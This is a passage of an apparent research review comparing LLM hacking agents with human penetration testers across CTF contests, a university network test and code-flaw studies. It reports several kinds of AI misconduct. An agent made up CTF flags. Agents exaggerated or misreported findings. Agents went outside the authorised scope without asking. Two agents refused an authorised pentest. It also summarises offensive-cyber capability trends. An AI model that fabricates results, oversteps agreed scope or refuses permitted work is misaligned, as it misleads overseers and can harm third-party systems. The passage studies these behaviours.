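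All 20 of those challenges were in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), and an agent could solve them without contacting another machine. About two-thirds of the challenges in the second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, required such contact. Palisade Research, which hosted the AI tracks at both contests, also entered its own agents. One of them, based on Claude Code, solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest but only five of 62 in the second, because its harness was not designed to interact with outside machines. CAI, an agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, solved 20 of those 62.

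The harness also affected results in other contests, so a contest result reflects the model and harness together. *CTFusion* (2026) entered three models in live contests in 2025, each with two harnesses. In one contest with 1,059 teams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 90th with one harness and did not place with the other. In the next contest, GPT-4.1 came 335th with the harness with which Claude had not placed, and 535th with the other.

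Agents have often started fast and then slipped down the rankings. Anthropic entered its model, Claude, in seven competitions in 2025. At one run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour, then only two more in the next two days. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Alias Robotics, reports early leads for CAI. At the July 2026 final of Codegate, a South Korean contest, an agent from the university KAIST was seventh on the first day (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*) and finished 18th (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). Twenty human teams had qualified (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*).

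| Contest | Agent | Early rank | Final rank | When the agent stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | CAI | 22nd at 3 hours | 859th of 8,129 | After 3 hours | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
| Airbnb, June 2025 | Claude | 4th at 1 hour | 39th of about 180 | Continued for two more days | Anthropic |
| Dragos OT CTF, 2025 | CAI | 1st at 7–8 hours | 6th of over 1,200 | After 24 of 48 hours | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
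| Codegate final, July 2026 | KAIST's agent | 7th on the first day | 18th | Not reported | 김, 유 |

These falls had different causes. At Airbnb, Claude kept working but ran out of challenges it could solve. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI's operators switched it off after three hours while the humans continued. At Dragos, CAI had solved 32 of 34 challenges when it stalled, and one of the remaining two was a challenge that no team solved.

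Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that CAI reached 10,000 points at Dragos 37% faster than the top five human teams. That figure compares average points per hour, and one of the five teams took over 20 hours. Without that team, the advantage is about 18%, and CAI was only ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team.

There is much less evidence about which challenges agents solve. The most useful comparison is in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), which entered an agent called CTFAgent in a live contest, where it ranked in the top 23.6%. Compared with the human teams that had the same total score, CTFAgent did better in cryptography and reverse engineering, worse in web and miscellaneous challenges, and about the same in forensics and in exploiting compiled programs. The weakness in web challenges may come partly from the harness,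 since these challenges usually require interacting with a live site.

In Anthropic's experience, by contrast, Claude mostly struggled on the same challenges as its human competitors. The one challenge that every agent failed in AI vs. Humans also had the lowest human success rate, about 14%. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, one of the harder contests, but neither did about 70% of the teams there. Its behaviour when stuck was less familiar. DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), which summarises a talk about the project, mentions that Claude made up flags at PlaidCTF. In a separate competition about defending networks, Claude could never log on to one server because it displayed an animated aquarium. Drawings of fish filled the model's working memory, the harness summarised them for a fresh copy of Claude, and the new copy lost track of the attempt to log on.

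By 2026, agents were winning some contests. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent that beat 21 other teams at a university event. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) explains how another winner ran several models in parallel. A small model quickly solved the easiest challenges, a slower one worked on the hard ones, and a coordinating model passed discoveries to any agent that seemed stuck. As of April 2026, though, agents working alone could not solve most challenges at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON's.

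Comparisons with unaided people are also getting harder to make, because a "human" ranking from 2026 may include a lot of machine work. In the 2026 benchmark contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents. At Codegate, 유 reports, the way teams combined several AI models helped decide who won. In November 2025, Hack The Box gave human-only teams and teams using AI the same 36 challenges. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than the humans, but one human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

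### What contests can show about attack paths

Most contest challenges correspond to one step of one route through the six-machine office, such as finding the flaw in the web server. A contest can show whether an autonomous machine finds that flaw and how quickly, but not whether it would have attacked the web server at all if a password was available in a shared folder. Contestants also know that each challenge should have a solution, and they rarely have to worry about being noticed. An agent that makes thousands of easily detected attempts may do very well in a contest but set off alarms in a real company.

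Repairs also work differently in real networks. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks* pointed out in 2016 that companies run old equipment and software they didn't write. Security staff often can't alter that software, and they may wait weeks for permission to install a patch. An attacker who finds an old, unpatched flaw has little need for a new one, so skill at finding new flaws may affect the choice of route less than contest results suggest.

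Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want contests to have teams attack and defend at the same time, because that tests whether an agent can adapt to an opponent. This would at least bring back choices like the ones the machines faced in 2016, when every repair had a drawback. Cyber ranges go further, since an attacker has to cross a whole network. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models have beaten the hardest range built by Britain's AI Security Institute. This shows that agents can get through a difficult network, but comparing their routes with people's requires a record of the agents' steps, and preferably also a record of people attacking the same range.

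## How LLM agents and human testers searched the same targets

Three studies from 2025 compared how LLM agents and people look for a way into the same systems. In one, agents and professional testers attacked a working university network, and in another, they attacked practice websites. In the third, security specialists reviewed agents' attacks on a training network and judged where a skilled tester would have chosen differently. The models in these studies are more than a year old, and newer ones have overcome some of their weaknesses.

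### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Lin and colleagues paid ten professional penetration testers $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science network. Jones (2025), a co-author of the study, identifies the university as Stanford in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. Most of the network's roughly 8,000 machines ran Unix-like systems, and the others included a few Windows machines and various small connected devices. Each tester had a student's account and four days of access, and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same kind of machine and had the same level of access.

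The agents and human testers were asked to find and exploit weaknesses anywhere on the network, not to reach a particular target. The results therefore show where they looked and how far they followed each lead, but reveal less about complete attack paths.

Each valid finding earned points for severity and for difficulty. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical weakness, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informative. For difficulty, the researchers rated how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and to exploit (E), each from 1 to 10. An attacker who exploited the weakness earned D + E, while one who only confirmed that it existed earned D − 0.2 × E.

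For example, some servers still accepted the manufacturer's default password, a critical weakness with a D of 3 and an E of 3. Logging in earned 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 points. Confirming the weakness without using it would have earned 8 + 3 − 0.6 = 10.4.

The full ranking had 15 places, nine of which are below.

| Rank | Attacker | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
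| 1 | Tester P1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Tester P2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Tester P4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Tester P7 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
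| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It rotated five models from three companies in the supervisor's role and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. With GPT-5 in every role, ARTEMIS beat five of the ten. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, beat two, and CyAgent, a simpler research agent, beat none. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance.

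Second place depends partly on the scoring. P4 had the highest severity score but exploited few of the weaknesses, so lost points for difficulty. Going by the ratings in the study's appendix, P4 would have been at least roughly level with the better ARTEMIS if unexploited weaknesses had simply earned D.

Lin and colleagues also ran each version of ARTEMIS only once, and they acknowledge that their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests. P1 had studied the network from outside before the test began. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the test can't show whether either side would have got past real defenders.

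### Similar steps, different follow-up

The human testers and ARTEMIS followed much the same cycle. They scanned the network, picked a target, probed it, exploited what they found and started again. Some of this resemblance may be built in, because Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with P2, one of the best testers, and used the comparison to design a second version of the harness.

ARTEMIS and the human testers differed in what they did after a scan turned up something interesting. P2, a human tester, found a directory server, which holds a list of accounts, and described it as "less interesting but still worth investigating later". P2 then exploited a mail server and never came back to the directory. A person has to leave most leads for later and never returns to some of them. When ARTEMIS found a directory server that answered without a password, it began working on that server immediately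 while continuing the rest of its search. It ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and just under three on average.

The best testers, though, were more likely to use a weakness they found to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. Eight of the ten testers found that they could take control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer from a web page. ARTEMIS also found TinyPilot devices, looked up their known weaknesses online and reported some minor faults in their settings, but it missed the open control page.

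Part of the problem was that ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with pages made for a mouse and a screen. It also wrongly reported that default passwords had worked on some logins, because the server returned a code that normally means success even though it had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the login page immediately. Seven of the 22 findings submitted by the two versions of ARTEMIS were invalid or duplicates, compared with two of the testers' 71.

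Text commands gave ARTEMIS an advantage on one old server. Six of the ten testers found a weakness in a Dell controller, which administrators use to manage a server remotely. An older controller had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers couldn't open its page, and the testers gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a command-line tool. This took no special skill, and the testers could presumably have done the same. Defenders can't count on an inconvenience like a page that won't load to keep an agent out.

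Lin and colleagues then investigated why ARTEMIS had missed weaknesses that people found. They chose four of these and asked the GPT-5 version to find each one at five levels of hint, the smallest being just the name of the machine, with up to two hours per attempt. ARTEMIS found the right weakness in eight of the 20 attempts, including each of the four at least once. The researchers concluded that it could carry out the attacks but often failed to recognise the opportunity.

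This is plausible, but ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each combination of weakness and hint, and the results were erratic. It found one weakness with the strongest hint and with a weak one, but missed it with the hint in between. When it had little information, it often reported something minor on the machine and then moved on.

### Ten practice websites and one real server

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second half of 2025. Wiz is a cloud security company, and Irregular tests AI models for security risks. The agents attacked ten practice websites, each with a hidden flag and a weakness modelled on a real incident. An experienced penetration tester had already solved all ten.

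All three models solved the same nine sites. Including failed runs, a success cost less than $1 on six of the sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. The researchers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the sites and asked them to find weaknesses anywhere on it. The agents no longer found all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested for superficial problems, while the human tester concentrated on a site once it looked interesting.

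The agents could be very quick when they had a single site to attack. On a practice banking site, one agent identified the site's web framework from the date format and layout of an ordinary error page. It went straight to a page that administrators often leave exposed with that framework, and got the flag in six steps.

On another site, the agents often missed a folder of uploaded files that was open to anyone. An experienced tester would normally find it early by running a standard tool that tries thousands of common folder names. The agents had such tools but wrote their own scripts, with their own lists of names. If the list lacked the right name, they went on to much more elaborate attacks. The site that no model solved required a password that was outside the target, in the public history of the company's code on GitHub, and none of the agents looked there.

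Something similar happened in a real investigation, when Wiz was trying to find out how an intruder had broken into a customer's server. The server's public address showed only a blank error page. The investigators ran a scan with about 60,000 folder names, which found three folders, and gave these to an AI agent. The agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls looking for a sophisticated flaw in those folders, without success. In about five minutes, the human investigator ran a new scan with 350,000 names and found a management page that was open to the internet and still accepted its default password.

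The comparison favored the investigator, who had watched the agent fail and so already saw the three folders as a likely dead end. The second list of names was also almost six times as long. The agent seems to have accepted its starting point without question, as Wiz Research and Irregular conclude, but a person given only those three folders might also have spent a while on them.

### Three contrasts from a training network

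Before building AEGIS, Tung and colleagues tried two existing agents, Cochise and OpenHands, on the network for Singapore's CIDeX 2025 exercise. Cochise is a specialised tool for attacks across several machines, while OpenHands is a general coding agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours.

Both agents were good at reconnaissance. Cochise never got a foothold, though. OpenHands got one in every run, but it didn't reach any other machines. Tung and colleagues looked at the decisions each agent made at the point where it got stuck, and described three contrasts with a skilled tester:

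- Test or assume. A tester who isn't sure whether an exploit will work tries it. Cochise rejected one that might have worked because the software's version number didn't match.
- Broad or narrow. A tester looks around before committing to an approach. Cochise kept working on minor information leaks from one web server and neglected the other machines. OpenHands scanned only the part of the internal network nearest to its foothold.
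- Pre-empt or react. A tester makes an unreliable connection more stable before going on. OpenHands lost its connection eight times across the three runs, and each time it simply broke in again the same way and resumed exploring.

No human testers took part in this comparison. Instead, the researchers judged what a skilled tester would typically have done, after seeing how the agents failed. Real testers don't always meet this standard. In the Stanford study, P2 forgot about a promising server, and everyone gave up on the old Dell controller. Network problems also ended all the runs in this comparison, so the agents might not have remained stuck.

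### Why agents look broad in one study and narrow in another

ARTEMIS followed up more leads at once than a person could, while Cochise barely looked beyond one web server.

| Study and agent | What the agent had to search | Where it looked | How far it followed leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, ARTEMIS | About 8,000 machines | Many machines at once | Often reported a weakness and moved on |
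| Wiz Research and Irregular, single sites | One website | That site | To the flag, on nine of ten sites |
| Wiz Research and Irregular, whole domain | All the practice sites | Many sites, in no clear order | Less far than on single sites |
| Wiz Research and Irregular, real server | Three folders | Those three folders | About 500 tool calls, no success |
| Tung and colleagues, Cochise | A 46-host network | Mostly one web server | No foothold |
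| Tung and colleagues, OpenHands | The same network | Its foothold and the nearest part of the network | A foothold, but no lateral movement |

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "broad", which can mean that an attacker looks in many places or that it tries many methods in each place. The agent on the real server tried many methods in three places, while ARTEMIS looked in many places but often stopped at the first thing it found.

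Starting information explains much of this. Agents in these studies tended to search whatever area they were given, large or small, without narrowing or questioning it. In the six-machine office, an agent told to test everything might report a minor fault on every machine and never follow up the password in the shared folder. If its operator mentioned that the web server looked suspicious, it might spend an hour there and never reach the shared folder. A person can correct this while the agent is running. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), human interventions could redirect an agent's exploration and help it get further.

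Cochise stayed in one place although it had a whole network to search, so the harness must matter too. ARTEMIS turns its instructions into a long list of tasks before it starts, and when one sub-agent gets stuck, the others continue. Cochise and OpenHands each discovered and attacked the network in a single workflow, so one bad decision could stall the whole attack.

The best evidence for the effect of the harness is GPT-5's performance in the Stanford study, where it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. By Jones's account, Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS was the only participant, human or machine, still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. ARTEMIS kept going because, when its supervisor marked the work complete, the harness summarised the progress, cleared the model's working memory and started a new session.

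The harness made little difference on smaller problems. On Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A good harness seems to help a model manage a large search without making it better at any single attack.

The choice of model also matters. The two versions of ARTEMIS had almost the same harness but scored 42 points apart. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the models. However, the higher-scoring version also switched supervisors between sessions to add variety, which may have helped by itself.

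Instructions may account for some of the early submissions. According to the study's appendices, the human testers were told to give a client the best value and to put severe weaknesses first, while the agents were told to "find, exploit, and log all vulnerabilities" they could. An agent that reports a minor fault and moves on is following those instructions fairly closely. Wiz Research and Irregular also noticed that agents kept working after partial progress when they had a definite goal, such as a flag to find. Without one, they produced more false positives and exaggerated what they had found.

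No study separated all these influences. The Stanford results compare different harnesses running the same model, and the practice website results compare a narrow scope with a broad one. Both comparisons are small, but they are enough to show that "agents search broadly" and "agents search narrowly" are both poor generalisations. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that Incalmo, which found nothing at Stanford, reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks, while the next-best system reached them in three. Lin and colleagues blamed Incalmo's failure at Stanford on its rigid task plan, which may have suited the laboratory networks much better.

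### What the models of 2026 have changed

RAND, an American research institute, has tested people and agents on the same challenges a few months apart. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had help from AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three multi-step attack chains, and almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. The differences between the two groups were generally not statistically significant.

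Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had had up to eight hours. The operators gave Claude Code only simple instructions that required no security knowledge, and stepped in when a process hung.

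The retest used newer models that could run commands themselves, whereas participants in the earlier trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice. In at least one run, a model also had an unfair advantage because it used progress that an earlier model had left on the target. RAND measured whether the agents succeeded and how quickly, so the results offer little evidence of how they searched. The targets had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include them.

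Even so, the best agents now get beyond a foothold. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a shorter attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing the models could use brought roughly the same gain in progress, with no sign of a plateau. Agents therefore stop early partly because their computing budget is limited. OpenAI's latest models have since beaten the institute's hardest cyber range.

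AI models have also quickly improved at longer tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that rate continued, agents in December 2026 could handle tasks about six times as long as agents could in September 2025. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes newer models solving some of the firm's private challenges that earlier models couldn't, including some that combine several weaknesses.

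Some habits from 2025 have lasted, however. In *Watching Agents Work*, presented in 2026, Koyalwar of the security-tool maker ProjectDiscovery audited attacks on 54 practice websites by four open models and by Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.8. The agents rarely surveyed a site methodically. In most successful runs, they guessed the exact weakness to test on a page, and the guess was usually right. This was faster and cheaper than a systematic search would have been, and it resembles the quick work on the practice banking site. The study had no human participants, so Koyalwar's claim that people work differently rests on general knowledge of testing methods.

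Koyalwar also read 54 failed runs. The agent failed to find the weakness in only one of them. In 46, it attacked the right weakness but couldn't finish the attack. One agent named the right technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Another read the correct machine name in a file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong machine.

This is close to the opposite of the Stanford result, where ARTEMIS could carry out attacks but overlooked the opportunities for them. The size of the search probably explains much of the difference, because one website has far fewer places to look than 8,000 machines. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-5.5, most agents did much better at attacking web applications once they knew the vulnerable addresses. Exploration and planning multi-step attacks were both still bottlenecks for those models in mid-2026.

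Researchers disagree about what holds agents back in longer attacks. Markovic describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026, which found that agents could handle individual stages but lost track of passwords, connections and routes as they moved from one stage to the next. The review attributes most failures of lateral movement to agents having an outdated picture of the network.

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested whether better memory would help the PentestGPT agent break into three practice machines. They compared an older version running Kimi K2.5 with a newer one running Claude Opus 4.8. The newer version solved all three machines, and the older one solved only the easiest. Adding a record of what the agent had already examined helped neither version. In the failed runs they could review, the older agent had the evidence it needed for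 the next step but never turned it into an attack to try. The study can't show why the newer version did better, because solutions to all three machines are public and the two versions differed in both model and harness.

Both explanations may be right, each for different tasks. An attack on one machine gives an agent less to keep track of than an attack across a network, where a password can expire or a connection can drop. Tung and colleagues found that their two agents kept track of what they had seen, at least during reconnaissance, and failed because they judged poorly what to do with it.

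False positives have also persisted. Failure to check whether an action had worked was a recurring problem in the review. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by NetSPI and Synack, which sell penetration testing and so have an interest in the result. They tested 22 combinations of model and harness on five web applications between May and August 2026, and compared the results with 425 assessments by 88 people in their training programme. The best model in the best harness detected 44% of the known weaknesses, while entry-level testers detected 49%. In one test, an agent with access to the source code reported 87 findings where there were 32 known weaknesses, so a person would need to check at least 55 findings, some of which could be real weaknesses missing from the list.

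In the same study, experts and agents each found 23 of the 26 known types of weakness in one public application, and together they found all 26. Both groups found 20 of the types, and each found three that the other missed. People could therefore find most of what the agents found there, but a defender who relied on either group alone would have left three types of weakness open.

Lin and colleagues expected that agents able to operate a screen would have much less difficulty with graphical interfaces, but none of these 2026 studies compared such agents with people. The studies also didn't test professionals and the newest agents on the same live network, so it is still unclear whether a current agent would find the open TinyPilot page or, like ARTEMIS, report a minor fault and move on.

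## Whether agents find new routes or repeat the same ones

An attack route can be new in three senses. It may be unpublished, such as one that uses a kind of flaw in the office's login server that no researcher has described. It may be documented but rarely taken, like the one through the old Dell controller at Stanford that human testers gave up on. Or it may be new only compared with the same attacker's other attempts. Only the third sense involves variety, so an agent that used the same unpublished flaw in every run would be taking a new route without any variety.

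### Forty testers on one network

The most detailed comparison of routes comes from *Beyond Automation*, a November 2026 study by Yu, Zhang and colleagues. They recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and paired them by level of experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use any LLM. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same network, starting with one address and a list of what they were allowed to attack. The network had an outer zone open to the internet and three internal zones behind a firewall. The researchers also let the agent attack the network once by itself.

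Experts scored each valid finding from 1 to 8 points for severity.

| | 20 unaided testers | 20 assisted testers | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Distinct findings, whole group | 62 | 104 | 22 |
| Testers with a finding on an internal machine | 3 | 13 | None |
| Out-of-scope actions | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The assisted tester had more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, but an unaided tester had the highest individual score, 158, compared with 135 for the best assisted tester.

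Assisted and unaided testers had 46 findings in common. Assisted testers found another 58 that unaided testers did not, and unaided testers found 16 that assisted testers did not, including ten of high severity and one critical. Together the two groups account for 120 of the study's 128 distinct findings, so the other eight must have come only from the agent's solo run. Neither the people nor the agent had found everything, even in the outer zone.

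The 16 findings that only unaided testers made are limited evidence of a human speciality, because some of the difference could be chance. Two groups of unaided testers would also have missed some of each other's findings, and another 20 assisted testers might have made some of the 16. The study did not compare two groups of the same kind.

The routes into the internal zones differed more clearly. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached them, 12 entered through the same application, GoFinance. Only three unaided testers did, and two of them went through the network's gateway instead. No assisted tester succeeded that way. One told the agent to attack the gateway, but the attempt failed. The agent then switched approaches and eventually got in through GoFinance.

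Yu and colleagues conclude that attack paths tend to repeat when testers use the same model and harness. Another explanation is that GoFinance was the easiest way in, and that most unaided testers would also have used it if more had got that far. Three people are too few to rule this out. The agent alone didn't get in through GoFinance. It kept working on a different website in the outer zone, where it collected valid findings that didn't get it any further. The 12 matching routes therefore came from people and the agent together, and the model did not reliably choose that route by itself.

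The study used one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on one network, with one run of the agent alone. A single run can't show how much the agent's routes vary, and the model is not among the strongest of late 2026.

### Routes outside the agreed scope

An attacker who ignores the agreed scope has more routes to choose from, such as one through the payslip printer's servers. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers took at least one out-of-scope action, compared with two of the 20 unaided testers. Four assisted testers accounted for 87% of their group's 505 out-of-scope actions, so the total overstates how far a typical tester strayed. Without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers and two of 16 unaided testers still went out of scope.

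Most of these testers probably didn't set out to break the rules. In one case, the agent found a part of the network not on the list and started testing it without asking. In another, the agent suggested an out-of-scope network as one of several options, and the tester picked it. The agent treated this as permission and continued even after recognising that the original instructions didn't include the network.

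Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Sixty of them usually give an LLM agent a whole goal and let it plan the steps, and 43% of these said the agent going out of scope was one of their most frequent problems. Among people who made more of the decisions themselves, the share was between 6% and 26%. One respondent suspected that agents lose track of the scope when the harness condenses a long session to save memory.

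### Why copies of one model may converge

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies of a model with the same instructions, harness and observations assign the same probabilities, so their choices differ only by chance. Human hackers' choices also differ because of their training, habits and past jobs.

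Suppose a model attacking the office takes the shared-folder route 80% of the time, the route through the administrator's laptop 19% of the time, and the web-server route 1% of the time. The chance that two runs take the same route is 0.8² + 0.19² + 0.01², or about 68%. The chance that none of fifty runs takes the web-server route is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If a second model takes that route 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of its first ten runs does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Running the same model repeatedly is a slow way to find routes it rarely takes, and a model that is more likely to take them can find them much faster.

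Training may further narrow the range of attacks a model is likely to try, because rewarding whatever succeeds encourages the model to repeat it. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a study of attacks on language models rather than networks, such training reduced a measure of attack variety from about 0.23 to 0.14 in each of three runs.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of agents converging in other kinds of work. When 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents that could talk to each other had to create something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run the same model,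 but still less than people in the same situation.

In the largest set of repeated attacks, the variety of routes differed widely between models. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four models 100 times against a server with three deliberately weak services and recorded the order in which each run moved between phases, such as reconnaissance or attacking the web service. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different sequences in 100 runs, a small Qwen model 69, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 28, but that figure isn't comparable because an outage cut many of its runs short and it ran with a different randomness setting.

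There were only three services to attack, so the count of 98 sequences overstates the number of ways in. The sequences could differ only in the order of the phases, how often each one appeared and where the run stopped. Longer runs had more chances to differ, and GPT-4o-mini's were the longest. It attacked the file-transfer service first in 82 of its 100 runs, so a defender who watched that service closely would have had an early chance to catch most of the attacks.

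The harness also affected the results, because it listed the phases in its instructions and told a model to move on when it seemed stuck. The Qwen model tried a password from the file-transfer service on the remote-login service in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, while the other two models never did. The models also differed in how much of the session they could remember and how long they ran, so Erdem could not tell how much of this gap came from the models themselves. All four were small or old by 2026 standards.

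Developers often want attack agents to be repetitive. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes a score for how similar an agent's reasoning is across several runs, where high similarity counts as robustness. A company that pays for a test each quarter wants consistent results, but an agent that keeps taking the same reliable route will also keep missing the same vulnerabilities.

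### Repeated runs and mixed models

The best measurements of how much repetition helps come from studies where agents look for flaws in source code. These agents read code and don't cross a network, so each flaw they find is one possible step in an attack path.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten inexpensive models four passes each to rediscover 95 flaws in open-source software, and told them which files to examine. On average, one pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four. One pass from each of the four leading models together found 68 flaws on average, while four passes of the best single model found 65. Mixing models therefore helped only slightly for the same number of passes, and the researchers chose the four models after seeing the results. The benefit was larger relative to cost, since twelve passes split among three cheap models found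 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four passes cost $128.

Mixing models and giving them a generated briefing about the code still left 11 flaws that none of the forty passes found. Nine of these were in programs written in C.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 combinations of model and software on a real codebase whose flaws were not yet public. Together, the runs found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of them in two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws were found by only one model. When the same model was run twice, the share of findings that appeared in both runs ranged from 35% to 83%.

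The studies measured different things, so this variation doesn't necessarily contradict the examples of convergence. An agent can examine the same file in every run but notice the flaw in only some runs, so its results vary even though its choice of where to look doesn't. An attacker in a network has to make that choice again at every machine, and neither study measured those repeated choices.

Models also have different strengths. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 tasks in which they had to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed more tasks overall, 157 to GPT-5.5's 120, but GPT-5.5 completed more of the tasks involving the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 22 to 12. GPT-5.5 therefore solved at least ten kernel tasks that Mythos Preview missed, so an intruder who can afford several models has good reason to use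 more than one.

### Coordinated groups of agents

In August 2026, the newsletter of PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, reported "surprisingly little overlap" between what coordinated and independent agents found. The newsletter's figures come from the same Anthropic report as the examples of convergence.

Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents independently, each on an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets.

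The 12 flaws that both methods found are a small share of 266, but the overlap could not have exceeded the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, and 12 is more than half of those. Anthropic had also confined the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the coordinated group's findings were outside it. The coordinated group processed about four times as much text, 27 million tokens (chunks of text) against 6.5 million. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

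The coordinated agents built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which plausibly widened the search. But Anthropic didn't test independent agents that had the same budget and were free to look anywhere, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from coordination and how much from the freedom to choose where to look.

Agents that communicate can also spread one route through a group. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes agents that used attack methods other agents had posted on a message board, which made the group more capable. In the office, if one agent posts the stray password, the others can reach the payroll database without looking for another route. The group succeeds sooner, and the defender sees the same route many times.

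### Human steering

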